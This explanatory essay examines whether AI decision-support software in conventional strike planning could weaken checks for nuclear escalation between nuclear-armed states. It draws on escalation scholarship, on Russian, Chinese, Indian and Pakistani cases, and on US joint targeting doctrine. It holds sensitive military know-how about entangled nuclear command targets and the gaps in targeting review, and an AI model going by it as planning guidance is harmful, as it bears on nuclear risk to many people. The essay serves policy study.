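# AI decision-support software and escalation checks in conventional strike planning between nuclear-armed states

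## What is the concern?

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data for military staff. Depending on its design, it may also predict events, nominate targets or recommend actions, while a human formally decides. Some armed forces now use such software to plan conventional (non-nuclear) strikes. In a war between two nuclear-armed states, some targets that planners would want to hit for ordinary military reasons also serve the enemy's nuclear forces. An enemy that loses them may conclude that its opponent is trying to disarm it. The concern is that software could help put such a strike into a plan without anyone having weighed that risk.

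### The scenario

In *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, a policy brief published by the Arms Control Association in November 2024 for the incoming US administration, Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang imagine the first stage of an armed conflict between two nuclear-armed countries. One side decides on limited strikes to damage or degrade the other's conventional forces, and its military staff write an operational plan. Klare and Liang presume that the staff carefully vet the plan for any undesired pressure on the enemy's strategic assets. The staff know that some of the enemy's conventional and nuclear forces depend on the same command posts and communications, and that hitting a shared node could look like a pre-emptive attack on the nuclear forces. An escalation check is a step like this, in which a person, a list or a rule is used to identify whether a strike could push the enemy towards nuclear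 use.

The staff then receive software that helps them develop the plan. Klare and Liang make two claims about what could follow. The first, which concerns the software alone, is that poor coding or training on incomplete or faulty data could lead to "an unintended diminution of strategic escalation concerns" and possibly to "unintended strikes on enemy NC3 facilities". NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) comprises the sensors, links, command posts and procedures through which a state detects attack and directs its nuclear forces.

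The other claim also involves autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. According to the brief, there is an even greater risk that "oversight of escalation potential could fall between the ..." if the planning software and the weapons are both "to some extent autonomous".

Klare and Liang make this argument in a policy brief. They cite no experiment in which planning software dropped an escalation concern, and no incident in which a military struck the wrong target as a result. They have in mind a real programme, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which the US Department of Defense is building to connect its conventional command networks. The department lists integration with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where "appropriate", as a main line of effort. The system should give commanders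 AI software that processes battlefield data and lists possible responses. This makes the setting realistic, but it does not show that the software drops escalation concerns.

The claims are also vaguely worded. "Diminution" could describe a plan that never mentions escalation, or one that mentions it but gives it too little weight. "To some extent autonomous" covers almost any modern missile. "Presumably" matters because the scenario assumes that staff now perform the check that software might weaken. If they don't, software that neglects escalation would do less harm, because it wouldn't be displacing a working safeguard. Such software could also include escalation among the parameters it considers, since the brief acknowledges that these programs might assess options more quickly and thoroughly than people do, and take more parameters into account.

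This setting has become less hypothetical since 2024. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Department of Defense is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and giving nuclear uses lower priority. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that the US military used AI in the 2026 war against Iran to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting faster. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war did not test how AI-assisted planning works against a nuclear-armed enemy.

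### Entanglement and the software's three functions

The nuclear danger in the scenario comes from entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share sites, sensors, links or launchers, so that an attack on one affects the other. For example, *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes China's DF-26 as an intermediate-range missile that reportedly comes in a single version able to carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An opponent that destroys DF-26 launchers to protect its own air bases may therefore also destroy part of China's nuclear force, perhaps without knowing it.

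Where software could fail to account for that fact depends on what the software does. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, divides military decision support into three functions, and a single system may perform more than one of them.

Descriptive software organises and presents data to help a unit understand its situation. In the DF-26 case, it might show the launchers on a map. If the label reads only "missile launcher", the officer using the map does not learn that the missile may be nuclear.

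Predictive software looks for patterns to anticipate events, such as where the launchers will move next or how China would respond to losing them. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that such systems may do well where physical laws govern the outcome, as with the impact point of a ballistic missile, but may fail where they must infer thoughts and intentions from actions. Predicting an enemy's reaction to a strike requires inferring intentions.

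Prescriptive software recommends courses of action, which are worked-out options for carrying out a task, such as which aircraft strike which launchers with which weapons. Klare and Liang mainly have this function in mind, since the software they discuss helps to develop the plan. But as the SIPRI paper points out, software that recommends nothing may still lead a decision-maker to escalatory conclusions through the way it presents information. Later recommendations will also often draw on the same map and labels.

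The SIPRI paper also distinguishes between AI in NC3, AI in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons (such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone) and AI in non-nuclear military systems. Conventional strike planning falls into the last group. Chernavskikh and Palayer call the influence of military AI on nuclear escalation relatively underexplored, even where the AI has no direct place in nuclear systems. Wan (2026) similarly concludes in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* that growing interaction between nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities opens new paths to nuclear use, which neither national policies nor multilateral forums have explored thoroughly.

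### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the American research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. A strike can therefore be escalatory because the enemy sees it that way, even if the attacker does not.

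Escalation is deliberate when the attacker more or less knows that an act will cross a threshold and goes ahead, as the United States did when it sent B-52 bombers against Hanoi in December 1972. It is inadvertent when the attacker intends the act but does not expect it to cross the other side's threshold. RAND gives an example from strike planning. Late in NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defense target purely because the missiles suited the job. Nobody had used cruise missiles in that conflict before, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

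Accidental escalation follows from an event that nobody in charge intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

Planning software could contribute to accidental or inadvertent escalation, which are easy to confuse. Escalation is accidental if, for example, a program classifies a nuclear-armed launcher as a conventional one and the strike hits something no one meant to hit. It is inadvertent if the program correctly identifies a command post but omits its nuclear role, and the strike destroys exactly what the staff approved, with every system working as designed. Klare and Liang conflate the two, because "unintended strikes" sounds like an accident, while a "diminution" of concern describes inadvertent escalation.

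Reliable equipment, training and clear rules of engagement reduce accidents but do little about inadvertent escalation, which RAND attributes to leaders "failing to realize that there is a choice to be made". RAND advises studying the enemy's thresholds and one's own possible actions in advance, and alerting leaders and planners to the danger so that they account for it in their plans. An escalation check serves this purpose during planning. If software takes over part of the planning and nobody builds the check into it, staff may again not realise that they have a choice.

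Any escalation check has limits, with or without software. RAND observes that in many cases the enemy has no settled attitude to a given act until it takes place. Planners cannot know what destroying a radar would mean to Beijing or Moscow on the tenth day of a war as confidently as they can know the radar's coordinates.

### What "human in the loop" covers

Governments often respond to worries about military AI by promising to keep a human in the loop. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, gives the three usual categories of human control over weapons. A human in the loop must authorise the release of force. A human on the loop supervises a system that can detect and fire on targets by itself, and may have only limited time to veto an attack. When the human is off the loop, the system identifies, tracks and attacks targets with no human involvement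 or oversight.

States' promises about nuclear weapons do not cover conventional strike planning. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review commits the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. A plan to bomb a radar station with conventional weapons involves no such decision, even if the raid drives the enemy's leader to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, China and the United States shared the position that humans must maintain control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp welcome this as a first step, but it does not cover conventional strike planning either.

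Commanders have also offered assurances about conventional operations. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, confirmed that his forces used various advanced AI tools and said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Arab News, *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, 2026). Even if that is true in every case, the human bases the decision on what the plan contains. Bode warns that a human at the end of the process may be "ornamental rather than meaningful", and that focusing on the final decision diverts attention from earlier stages such as data preparation. The kind of omission Klare and Liang fear would occur at those earlier stages.

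### The claim as a chain

The argument contains six separate propositions, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. Some conventional strikes carry a risk of nuclear escalation.
2. Military planning now includes checks for that risk.
3. Software takes over part of the planning.
4. The software can leave the concern out.
5. The people who review the plan miss the omission.
6. No later stage catches it before the weapons strike.

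The feared outcome, a strike that goes ahead because software weakened a check, requires all six conditions. It is therefore no more likely than the least likely of them, and a solid defence at any one point would prevent it. This is the main reason for caution about the claim. For example, proof that a program can omit escalation would not show whether a staff officer would let the plan through.

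The need for several failures offers less protection than it suggests, however, because the failures can share a cause. If a database omits a target's nuclear role, the software that draws on it will miss that role, and so will reviewers who learn about the target from the same database. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or the absence of a warning without checking, makes this worse. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that decision support affects nuclear risk more by undermining the conditions in which human judgement can count than by removing people from the process.

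The brief presumes that escalation checks already exist, and there is some reason to doubt it. Acton and colleagues saw little evidence in 2018 that the US government and military had fully factored the risks of entanglement into war planning. In March 2022 a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged commanders to weigh escalation risk alongside the risks they already weighed to their forces, mission and strategy. CNAS (2022) defined escalation risk as the probability and consequence of an enemy responding with more intense force or widening the confrontation to new capabilities, targets or domains. This advice suggests that not all commanders were already weighing that risk. If the existing checks are patchy, software would have less of a safeguard to remove, but it would build the lack of one into every plan and produce those plans faster.

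A pilot or missile crew can at least question an order that looks wrong, but an autonomous weapon may leave nobody to do so. How much protection is lost depends on what the crew would have known. A crew given only the coordinates of a communications site would have little reason to suspect that the site also carries nuclear orders.

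## Why can a conventional strike lead to nuclear use?

A conventional strike on a communications site that also carries nuclear orders can make nuclear use more likely, even though it leaves the enemy's warheads intact. The enemy's leaders must work out what the attack means with less information than they had before it. If they conclude that the attacker has begun to disarm them, they may decide to use their nuclear weapons while they can. The nuclear strategy scholars Barry Posen, Caitlin Talmadge and James Acton developed much of this theory.

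### Posen, Talmadge and Acton

During the Cold War, Posen (1982) argued in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* that a major conventional war creates pressures that could drive leaders towards decisions they neither intend nor want, unless both sides recognise those pressures and guard against them. He was writing about NATO's northern flank, where a naval war would have taken Western forces close to the Soviet Union's missile submarines. His book *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) extends the argument to land and air warfare, and treats escalation as "a natural accompaniment" of conventional fighting. On this view, escalation doesn't require a malfunction, because armed forces suppress air defences and hunt submarines to win the conventional war, and this makes the enemy's nuclear forces more vulnerable.

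Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, applied Posen's framework to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. She argues that fear of nuclear weapons may keep two states from going to war, but once they are fighting, a threat to one side's nuclear weapons gives that side a reason to escalate. She uses "conventional counterforce" to mean using conventional weapons to degrade, destroy or endanger parts of a nuclear arsenal. According to Leveringhaus (2017), in *Article Review 85*, Talmadge includes four kinds of target: nuclear weapons and their components, the platforms that deliver them, the conventional forces that support them, and the networks used for command and surveillance. A planner who searched a database for "nuclear forces" would probably find the warheads and launchers, but could easily miss an escort submarine or a radio mast.

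Talmadge gives weight to physical damage, but even more to whether the enemy's leaders, who would have poor intelligence at the time, still believe in the attacker's restraint. Leveringhaus finds this part of the argument less developed because it relies on writings by Chinese academics and former officers, who may not think like the few people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Acton's article "Escalation through Entanglement" (2018) examines satellites, radars and transmitters, many of them far from any likely battlefield. His Belfer Center summary of the article, *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, describes "incidental attacks", which aim to disrupt the enemy's conventional operations but also undermine its ability to conduct nuclear ones. He also argues that either side's conventional strikes could create this danger.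 Analysts had scarcely considered since the Cold War that Chinese or Russian conventional strikes might push the United States towards nuclear use.

### Loss of early warning

Russia's ground-based early-warning radars detect incoming missiles and track objects in space. The tracking could help Russia attack satellites, so the United States might bomb a radar to protect its own satellites. Russian leaders would then lose part of their view of incoming missiles during a war with the country whose missiles they fear most, and they could mistake the strike for the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. Acton and colleagues also describe a case in which the United States destroys Russia's early-warning satellites. Russia might then begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles, so that it could fire them at very short notice if it also lost its radars or if they detected a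 nuclear strike. A false alarm at that point would leave very little time to correct it.

Acton identifies two other mechanisms by which strikes on the United States could lead to nuclear use. Suppose US defences are intercepting Russian conventional missiles fired at Europe, and Russia attacks the US early-warning system to get more of them through. US officials might believe Russia is clearing the way for a limited nuclear strike on the United States, an error Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Even if they don't, they may worry about what he calls the "damage-limitation window". US strategy aims to reduce the harm of a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles before launch and intercepting others in flight, and both tasks depend on sensors. Officials who see the sensors failing may feel they must act before they lose the chance to limit the damage.

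In either case, Acton thinks the United States would be more likely to issue a nuclear threat, or to attack anti-satellite weapons deep inside enemy territory to save its remaining sensors, than to use nuclear weapons. Such a threat or attack would also be escalatory.

New weapons can create reasons to attack existing targets. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, gives the example of boost-glide weapons, which a rocket accelerates to very high speed before they glide to their targets. Early-warning satellites would probably be the best existing way to detect their launch. If the United States fields conventional versions, Russian satellites that may previously have had no role in conventional war will gain one, and US planners will have a reason to attack them.

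### Loss of command links

The clearest example is China's shore-based radio transmitters. Talmadge (2021), in *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship*, told a commission of the US Congress that China uses the same very-low-frequency transmitters to reach its attack submarines and its ballistic missile submarines. In a war over Taiwan, the US Navy would want to cut off communications with the attack submarines. The transmitters would be easy to hit because they are large and fixed and reveal their position whenever they broadcast.

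The missile submarines would survive the strike, but Chinese leaders could no longer send them orders. The submarines could then launch only if their commanders had been given the authority to do so on their own, which Talmadge considers very unlikely. Chinese leaders might also find it hard to tell whether the United States meant to isolate the attack submarines or the missile submarines.

It is less certain how much this would alarm Chinese leaders. Talmadge notes that if they already regard their sea-based force as small and vulnerable, they might not react drastically if it became more so. In her 2017 article, she also notes that China's command arrangements have some redundancy, which could keep the loss of one link from causing a sudden crisis. Destroying a transmitter therefore matters most if China has few other ways to reach its forces, and an attacker may not know how many it has.

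### Attrition of missiles and bombers

A Chinese DF-26 missile launcher may be both a conventional and a nuclear target. Talmadge expects US planners to target all the launchers. China can reportedly swap the warheads quickly, so each launcher lost would reduce its nuclear capability, even if that launcher held a conventional warhead at the time.

The older DF-21 has nuclear and conventional versions that appear to belong to separate brigades in separate places, but those brigades are attached to the same bases. They may share roads, supply depots and perhaps command networks, and their launch sites look alike. An attacker needs very accurate intelligence to destroy only the conventional brigade. Talmadge notes that China may have mixed its forces deliberately to deter attacks on them, while other scholars doubt that the mixing was part of a strategy.

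Aircraft can create the same confusion. Acton and colleagues describe Russian bombers that take off with nuclear weapons so that an enemy can't destroy them on the ground. US forces might mistake them for conventionally armed bombers on their way to attack, and shoot them down. At sea, each mistake is more serious when a country has few missile submarines. In *Beijing’s Nuclear Option*, an essay reprinted by Majalla, Talmadge counted four Chinese ballistic missile submarines in 2018. An American crew hunting attack submarines could have destroyed half the force by mistaking two of them for its targets.

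### A limited campaign that looks like a disarming one

Damage can also accumulate until the enemy changes its view of the attacker's aims. For example, the United States would probably attack China's coastal air-defence radars to reach the conventional missiles that threaten Taiwan, but destroying the radars would also open corridors through which aircraft could reach China's nuclear forces. Meanwhile, US forces would be sinking the attack submarines that protect China's missile submarines, and hitting missile bases and transmitters.

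Talmadge accepts that Chinese leaders might tolerate any one of these losses, but she worries that the losses together might convince them that the United States wants to destroy their whole arsenal, perhaps before overthrowing the regime. They would be judging this with damaged sensors and communications, because US forces routinely try to blind an opponent. They might then use a nuclear weapon against the air bases that launched the attacks, or detonate one over the sea as a warning. A staff could therefore check each target separately, find every one acceptable and still approve a dangerous campaign.

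Talmadge's historical evidence comes from the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders at first dismissed Soviet nuclear threats. But after learning that Soviet officials had discussed attack plans with other countries, they became convinced on three occasions that a nuclear attack was imminent. They once suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators carried nuclear weapons. China put its rudimentary nuclear forces on alert. Archives later showed that Soviet leaders never meant to carry out the threats.

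The episode shows that leaders can misread an enemy badly, but it is weak evidence about a war today. China also tested a thermonuclear weapon during the crisis, and Talmadge acknowledges that it may have planned the test beforehand. Leveringhaus adds that scholars have not fully explored the archives, that China was emerging from the worst of the Cultural Revolution, and that its relations with the Soviet Union were far worse than US-Chinese relations in 2017. The crisis also grew out of an ambush and thinly veiled nuclear threats, whereas the theory concerns conventional strikes that damage nuclear forces.

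### Why thresholds differ by state

The same strike can be more dangerous against a state with a launch-on-warning posture, which plans to fire its missiles after its sensors detect a nuclear attack but before the warheads land. This plan depends on working sensors, so an attack on a radar puts more pressure on that state than on one that intends to absorb a nuclear strike and then retaliate. Russia and the United States both plan for such a launch, and Acton wrote in 2019 that China appeared to be considering it. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the US Department of Defense judged in 2025 that China already had radars and satellites to support a counterstrike before the first enemy warhead exploded. US planners who rely on an older picture of Chinese doctrine could therefore underestimate how much China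 values its early-warning radars.

A state's declared nuclear policy also affects the risk of escalation. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest in a SIPRI paper that a state with such a policy may be less inclined to escalate. Acton and colleagues report that almost all Chinese analysts trust the pledge, while foreign experts are more sceptical. Some Chinese officers have written that China should signal possible nuclear use if a conventional war threatened its arsenal or the regime's survival, though this is not official policy. Even if China kept its pledge, US officials could mistake the dispersal of its mobile missiles, meant to protect them, for preparations to fire.

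A smaller arsenal can absorb fewer losses. In 2021 Talmadge put China's arsenal in the low hundreds of warheads, compared with thousands each for Russia and the United States. China's arsenal has grown since, but losing ten launchers would still matter more to China than to Russia, and even more to Pakistan or North Korea. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that missiles fired between neighbours such as India and Pakistan arrive so quickly that leaders have little time to decide, although the risk of fallout on their own territory also gives those leaders a reason to hold back.

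Some states also threaten nuclear use to avoid losing a conventional war, even if the enemy has not attacked their nuclear forces. Talmadge names Russia and Pakistan, which promises such a response to an Indian invasion. Against such a state, a strike on an ordinary supply depot could carry nuclear risk if it helped cause a collapse at the front.

Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024. Wan reports that it now covers aggression by a non-nuclear state that has the support of a nuclear-armed one. The doctrine's conditions for possible nuclear use include reliable information that an enemy has launched aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons on a massive scale and that these have crossed the Russian border. A large conventional air raid could meet this condition before any weapon landed, regardless of its targets.

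The clause reflects an older Russian concern with what Russian strategists call "air-space war". In *Entanglement*, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov warn that even a local conventional conflict could turn rapidly and unintentionally into a global nuclear war. They say that politicians and military experts, including Russian ones, underestimate the danger because they assume escalation would be deliberate. That assumption makes misreading more likely, since leaders who don't believe in inadvertent escalation will tend to interpret damage to a radar as intentional escalation.

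Doctrines are also written partly to deter, so their wording doesn't reliably predict what leaders will do. Recent wars have provided a partial test.

### Strikes on nuclear-related sites in 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit a radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and satellite images showed damage to the site. A few days later, drones also targeted a radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan. Both radars help warn Russia of ballistic missile attacks. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine, then in force, listed attacks on critical state or military sites as possible grounds for nuclear use if the attacks would disrupt a nuclear response. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either attack.

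In June 2025, Ukraine used 117 drones to attack airfields across Russia in an operation called Spider Web. Wan says the apparent targets were the long-range aircraft that had been firing cruise missiles at Ukraine, and reports an estimate that 10 to 13 of the disabled bombers could also carry nuclear weapons. The aircraft's dual role is not in doubt, but the exact number is uncertain because the estimate comes from an article on the Russian news site Pravda.ru. Some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response and some military bloggers demanded one, but Wan found no such calls from officials.

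India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after a terrorist attack in Indian-controlled Kashmir. On 10 May India struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, a base for transport and tanker aircraft close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan retaliated with conventional strikes on Indian military sites. Its military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls nuclear decisions, but the defence minister then denied that any meeting had taken place. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day. Wan describes a flood of fabricated content during the conflict, some of it generated by AI, including false reports of successes against strategic targets. Pakistani leaders could have received false reports of a nuclear-related loss along with accurate reports of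 damaged runways.

These cases are evidence that a strike on a nuclear-related site does not automatically lead to nuclear use. Russia lost bombers and suffered damage to its warning network, and its leaders held back even though a literal reading of their doctrine gave them grounds to threaten more. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to fear that it would follow the strikes with a nuclear attack or that it could destroy the rest of their arsenal. The theory of inadvertent escalation depends heavily on that fear. If the United States had inflicted the same damage, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether a nuclear attack or further strikes on their arsenal would follow.

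Wan points out that after Ukraine's Spider Web operation, Russia had to judge whether Western states had taken part and whether Ukraine meant to weaken Russia's nuclear forces. Ukraine reportedly did not inform the United States beforehand. If the United States had secretly taken part, its role could have revived Russia's fear of an attack on its nuclear forces.

The fighting between India and Pakistan is the closest test, since both have nuclear weapons, but it was short and India did not mount a sustained campaign against Pakistan's nuclear forces. Three cases are also weak evidence about how likely a rare event is. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear use, there would still have been about a 73 per cent chance that all three ended without it.

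### The case that leaders would hold back

Charles Glaser disputes the idea that major powers could lose their second-strike forces, the nuclear forces expected to survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate. With Steve Fetter, he argued in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016) that the United States had poor prospects of preserving a useful ability to limit the damage from Chinese retaliation, and should stop trying. If a country's second-strike forces remain survivable, a leader who loses a radar or a few launchers can wait for better information, because the country will still be able to retaliate the next day.

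Talmadge accepts much of this. Her 2017 article finds that even the most intense US conventional operations would be unlikely to threaten China's intercontinental missiles physically, because their brigades are far from any fighting over Taiwan. But she doubts that Chinese leaders would feel confident of this in the middle of a war. She cites research suggesting that US forces could track and destroy mobile missiles better than their failed hunt for Iraqi Scuds in 1991 implies. Chinese leaders could fear for their missiles even if they only thought this research might be right. Survivable forces therefore reduce the risk but do not remove it, and the reassurance is stronger for Russia's large arsenal than for Pakistan's.

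Cunningham and Fravel (2019), in *Dangerous Confidence?*, reviewed Chinese-language sources and interviewed members of China's strategic community. They found deep scepticism that anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, and concluded that Chinese leaders would be reluctant to use even a few nuclear weapons. China's operational doctrine describes only retaliatory nuclear strikes. These findings count against Talmadge's scenario, which she concedes is her own deduction, in which China uses a small nuclear strike to force an end to the war. The study's weakness is that it records what people said in peacetime, when China's arsenal was not under attack.

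Other scholars doubt that conventional attacks on nuclear-armed states are as dangerous as the theory implies. *Threading the Needle* (2025) summarises the dispute. One group holds that a nuclear power can use conventional force for limited aims because the attacker's nuclear weapons make it too damaging or risky for the victim to escalate in response to defeat. The other group replies that leaders may lose control of events despite their best efforts. The May 2025 crisis fits the first view, but a single crisis that ended well is also compatible with the second.

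Dennis Blair, a former commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, once put the likelihood of a US-Chinese nuclear exchange "somewhere between nil and zero". In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), a reply to Talmadge published by Arcanum, he maintained that the nuclear threshold between the two countries is very high. He took her argument to assume that the United States would open any conflict with a full-scale air and missile assault. Talmadge also calls the risk very low in absolute terms, but she and Blair differ over how much restraint to expect. Blair's objection matters for planning because commanders can choose the scale of the first strikes and whether they reach the Chinese mainland. Talmadge doubts that a president would spare mainland bases while missiles from them were killing US troops. A staff that recommended sparing them would be accepting losses it could roughly estimate in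 order to reduce a nuclear risk it had no way to estimate.

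## Where does a strike plan get checked for escalation today?

In the US armed forces, a decision on whether to strike mainland bases would go through the joint targeting cycle, the procedure a force drawn from several services uses to select targets, match weapons to them and assess the results. The latest publicly available version of the doctrine is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Under it, officers can raise concerns about nuclear escalation in almost every phase, but no step requires anyone to assess that risk. A good staff might still do the careful vetting that Klare and Liang assume in their Arms Control Association brief, or a commander could order it.

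### One transmitter through six phases

According to Talmadge, China has radio transmitters that carry orders to both attack submarines and ballistic missile submarines. In phase 1, the joint force commander, who leads the multi-service force, issues objectives and targeting guidance based on direction from the president and the secretary of defense. If one objective is to stop Chinese attack submarines from threatening the US fleet, such a transmitter becomes an attractive target. Political leaders can also rule it out at this point, for example by forbidding strikes on the Chinese mainland. The commander would then write the ban into the rules of engagement, the directives that limit when and how US forces may fight. Such a ban is the firmest check available because it binds everyone who works on the plan afterwards, but somebody has to think of it before the target appears.

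In Phase 2, target development, intelligence analysts study how the enemy's systems fit together and open an electronic folder on each potential target. They consider what a site does, whether another site could take over its function, and its "importance within the strategic structure". An analyst who knows that the transmitter also serves missile submarines can record this during this phase. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that such functional characteristics "are often difficult to discern".

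The commander may then ask intelligence agencies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the CIA, to vet the target. They check that the command has described it correctly and point out anything to consider before attacking it. The doctrine reserves vetting for targets that the commander thinks the staff could easily mischaracterise, or that have "potential dual use", a term that usually refers to sites with both civilian and military users. It advises against vetting every target, because that would overload the agencies. The commander can still attack, whatever the agencies reply. Vetting could bring out the transmitter's nuclear role, but only if the commander already had some reason to ask.

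Next, a board or similar body validates the target by confirming that striking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The body considers escalation only if the guidance or the rules cover it.

In phase 3, capabilities analysis, planners work out how to disable the transmitter, which weapons could do it, whether the attack is feasible and what effects it would have. The effects estimate is the most natural place for an escalation check, because planners must identify second-order and higher-order effects as well as the immediate damage. The doctrine's examples of higher-order effects are the diplomatic and public-relations consequences of civilian harm and the cost of rebuilding after the war. Elsewhere the doctrine tells planners to consider "especially political-military effects", which would cover a nuclear response, and says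 that these become harder to estimate as they spread. But its main chapters use the word "escalation" only once, in reference to "escalation of force" guidance, which governs how troops step up their use of force.

The commander decides in phase 4. For each target, the staff compile a file that describes the target and sets out the weapon options, the expected collateral damage, and the chance that the attacking aircraft or missiles will get through. A coordination board, with members from the staff and each component of the force, normally reviews the prioritised list before the commander approves, amends or rejects it. An intelligence officer on the board could warn that Beijing might read the strike as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. But the board deals mainly with broad priorities, and under the doctrine it should avoid becoming too involved in tactical decisions, so it might never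 discuss one transmitter on a long list.

The intelligence agencies can also repeat any concerns they raised during vetting. If the US were learning a lot by intercepting the transmitter's signals, the National Security Agency would assess how much intelligence it would lose from the strike. The doctrine includes a named assessment for the loss of an intelligence source, but none for the risk of a nuclear response. US Strategic Command, which oversees the country's nuclear forces, supplies other commands with analysis and long-range strike planning, but it has no stated duty to review their conventional targets for nuclear risk.

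In phase 5, the units that will carry out the attack plan it in detail. Their planners can see why the staff chose the target, so they could question the strike if the folder mentioned the missile submarines. Before the attack, staff also confirm that the target still contributes to the commander's objectives.

Targets that appear at short notice go through a faster process called dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24-hour period. The same general standards apply, but staff may know less about the target when they attack it. The Joint Chiefs give mobile ballistic missiles as an example of targets that may need an immediate response. They also say that, in a major campaign, a commander may accept more risk to civilians and friendly forces in order to hit weapons of mass destruction quickly. A DF-26 launcher, possibly nuclear-armed, could therefore go through the process that leaves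 the least time for an escalation check. Commanders are supposed to plan for such targets in advance, which gives them a chance to set limits before a launcher appears.

In phase 6, combat assessment, analysts judge the damage to the target, how well the weapons worked and whether to strike again. Of the higher-order effects, the doctrine has them assess only collateral damage in this phase. They would report that the transmitter was off the air, but someone else would have to notice that China had put its nuclear forces on alert. The coordination board hears a forecast of enemy action at its meetings, so an intelligence officer could bring up China's alert there before the next round of strikes.

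### Lists, senior approval and legal review

A no-strike list is a register of places that forces may not attack. In US doctrine it covers sites that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and the embassies of countries outside the war. A military transmitter would not qualify under the law of war, but a political decision written into the rules of engagement could add it. NATO's list can also reflect policy. The North Atlantic Council, where member governments are represented, designates the protected sites, and Germany insisted in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), that policy may be the reason for an entry. The council could therefore protect a site connected with an enemy's nuclear forces purely to avoid escalation.

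The transmitter probably fits better on a restricted target list, which contains valid targets that forces may attack only within stated limits. An entry can require staff to consult a particular national agency before a strike, and only the headquarters that set a restriction can approve an exception. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine gives the example of mobile-phone towers, restricted for military convenience because destroying them might also cut off US forces that use them. A commander could also restrict a target because of nuclear risk. Planning software could easily follow such an entry, but it could not apply the same concern to a similar site that nobody had listed.

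A target is sensitive if the planned attack on it warrants review by the president or the secretary of defense. Regional commanders normally set the criteria, which can include expected civilian casualties, environmental harm, public reaction and "adverse political or diplomatic ramifications". The last of these could easily cover a strike that threatens China's nuclear forces, although the doctrine's example is a target near a neighbouring country's territory. The doctrine also describes a ballistic missile site, but it counts as sensitive because the expected collateral damage exceeds the permitted level. The detailed instruction on sensitive targets may deal with nuclear-related sites explicitly, but outsiders can't tell because it is listed as secret (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017).

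Military lawyers also review target selection, but they check whether a strike is legal, not whether it risks escalation. A transmitter that sends orders to an enemy's attack submarines is a lawful target if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The lawyers must also consider whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with that advantage. The doctrine's legal appendix does not cover whether the strike might provoke nuclear use. A lawyer could approve the attack without learning that the transmitter also serves missile submarines.

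### Civilian harm has a method, escalation has judgement

Collateral damage estimation is an example of a formal check. Trained and certified staff follow a repeatable method, set out in its own instruction, to estimate the casualties and damage each type of weapon would cause. If the estimate exceeds the limit for the region, they refer the target to the secretary of defense or the president. Commanders may not decide by the estimate alone, but they see an estimate for every target to which planners have matched a weapon. After the strike, analysts can compare the estimate with what happened.

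Public doctrine has no comparable procedure for escalation. Checking for it depends on what leaders forbid in advance and on what individual officers think to raise. One likely reason is the lack of data. Engineers can test how far a bomb throws fragments, but nobody has a record of conventional strikes leading to nuclear use that could be used to estimate the risk. A numerical score for escalation could therefore look much more reliable than it is.

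Researchers have tried to provide more structured methods. The US defence research organisation CNA (2020) found a lack of practical concepts for managing escalation and proposed a step-by-step process for evaluating courses of action against nuclear-armed rivals. RAND's *Understanding Escalation* (2025) offers the US Army and policymakers the basis for a framework that draws on history, theory and Chinese and Russian views. RAND has also built a prototype computer model, which Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues (2025) describe in *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)*. There is no public sign that any of this research has become a required step in targeting.

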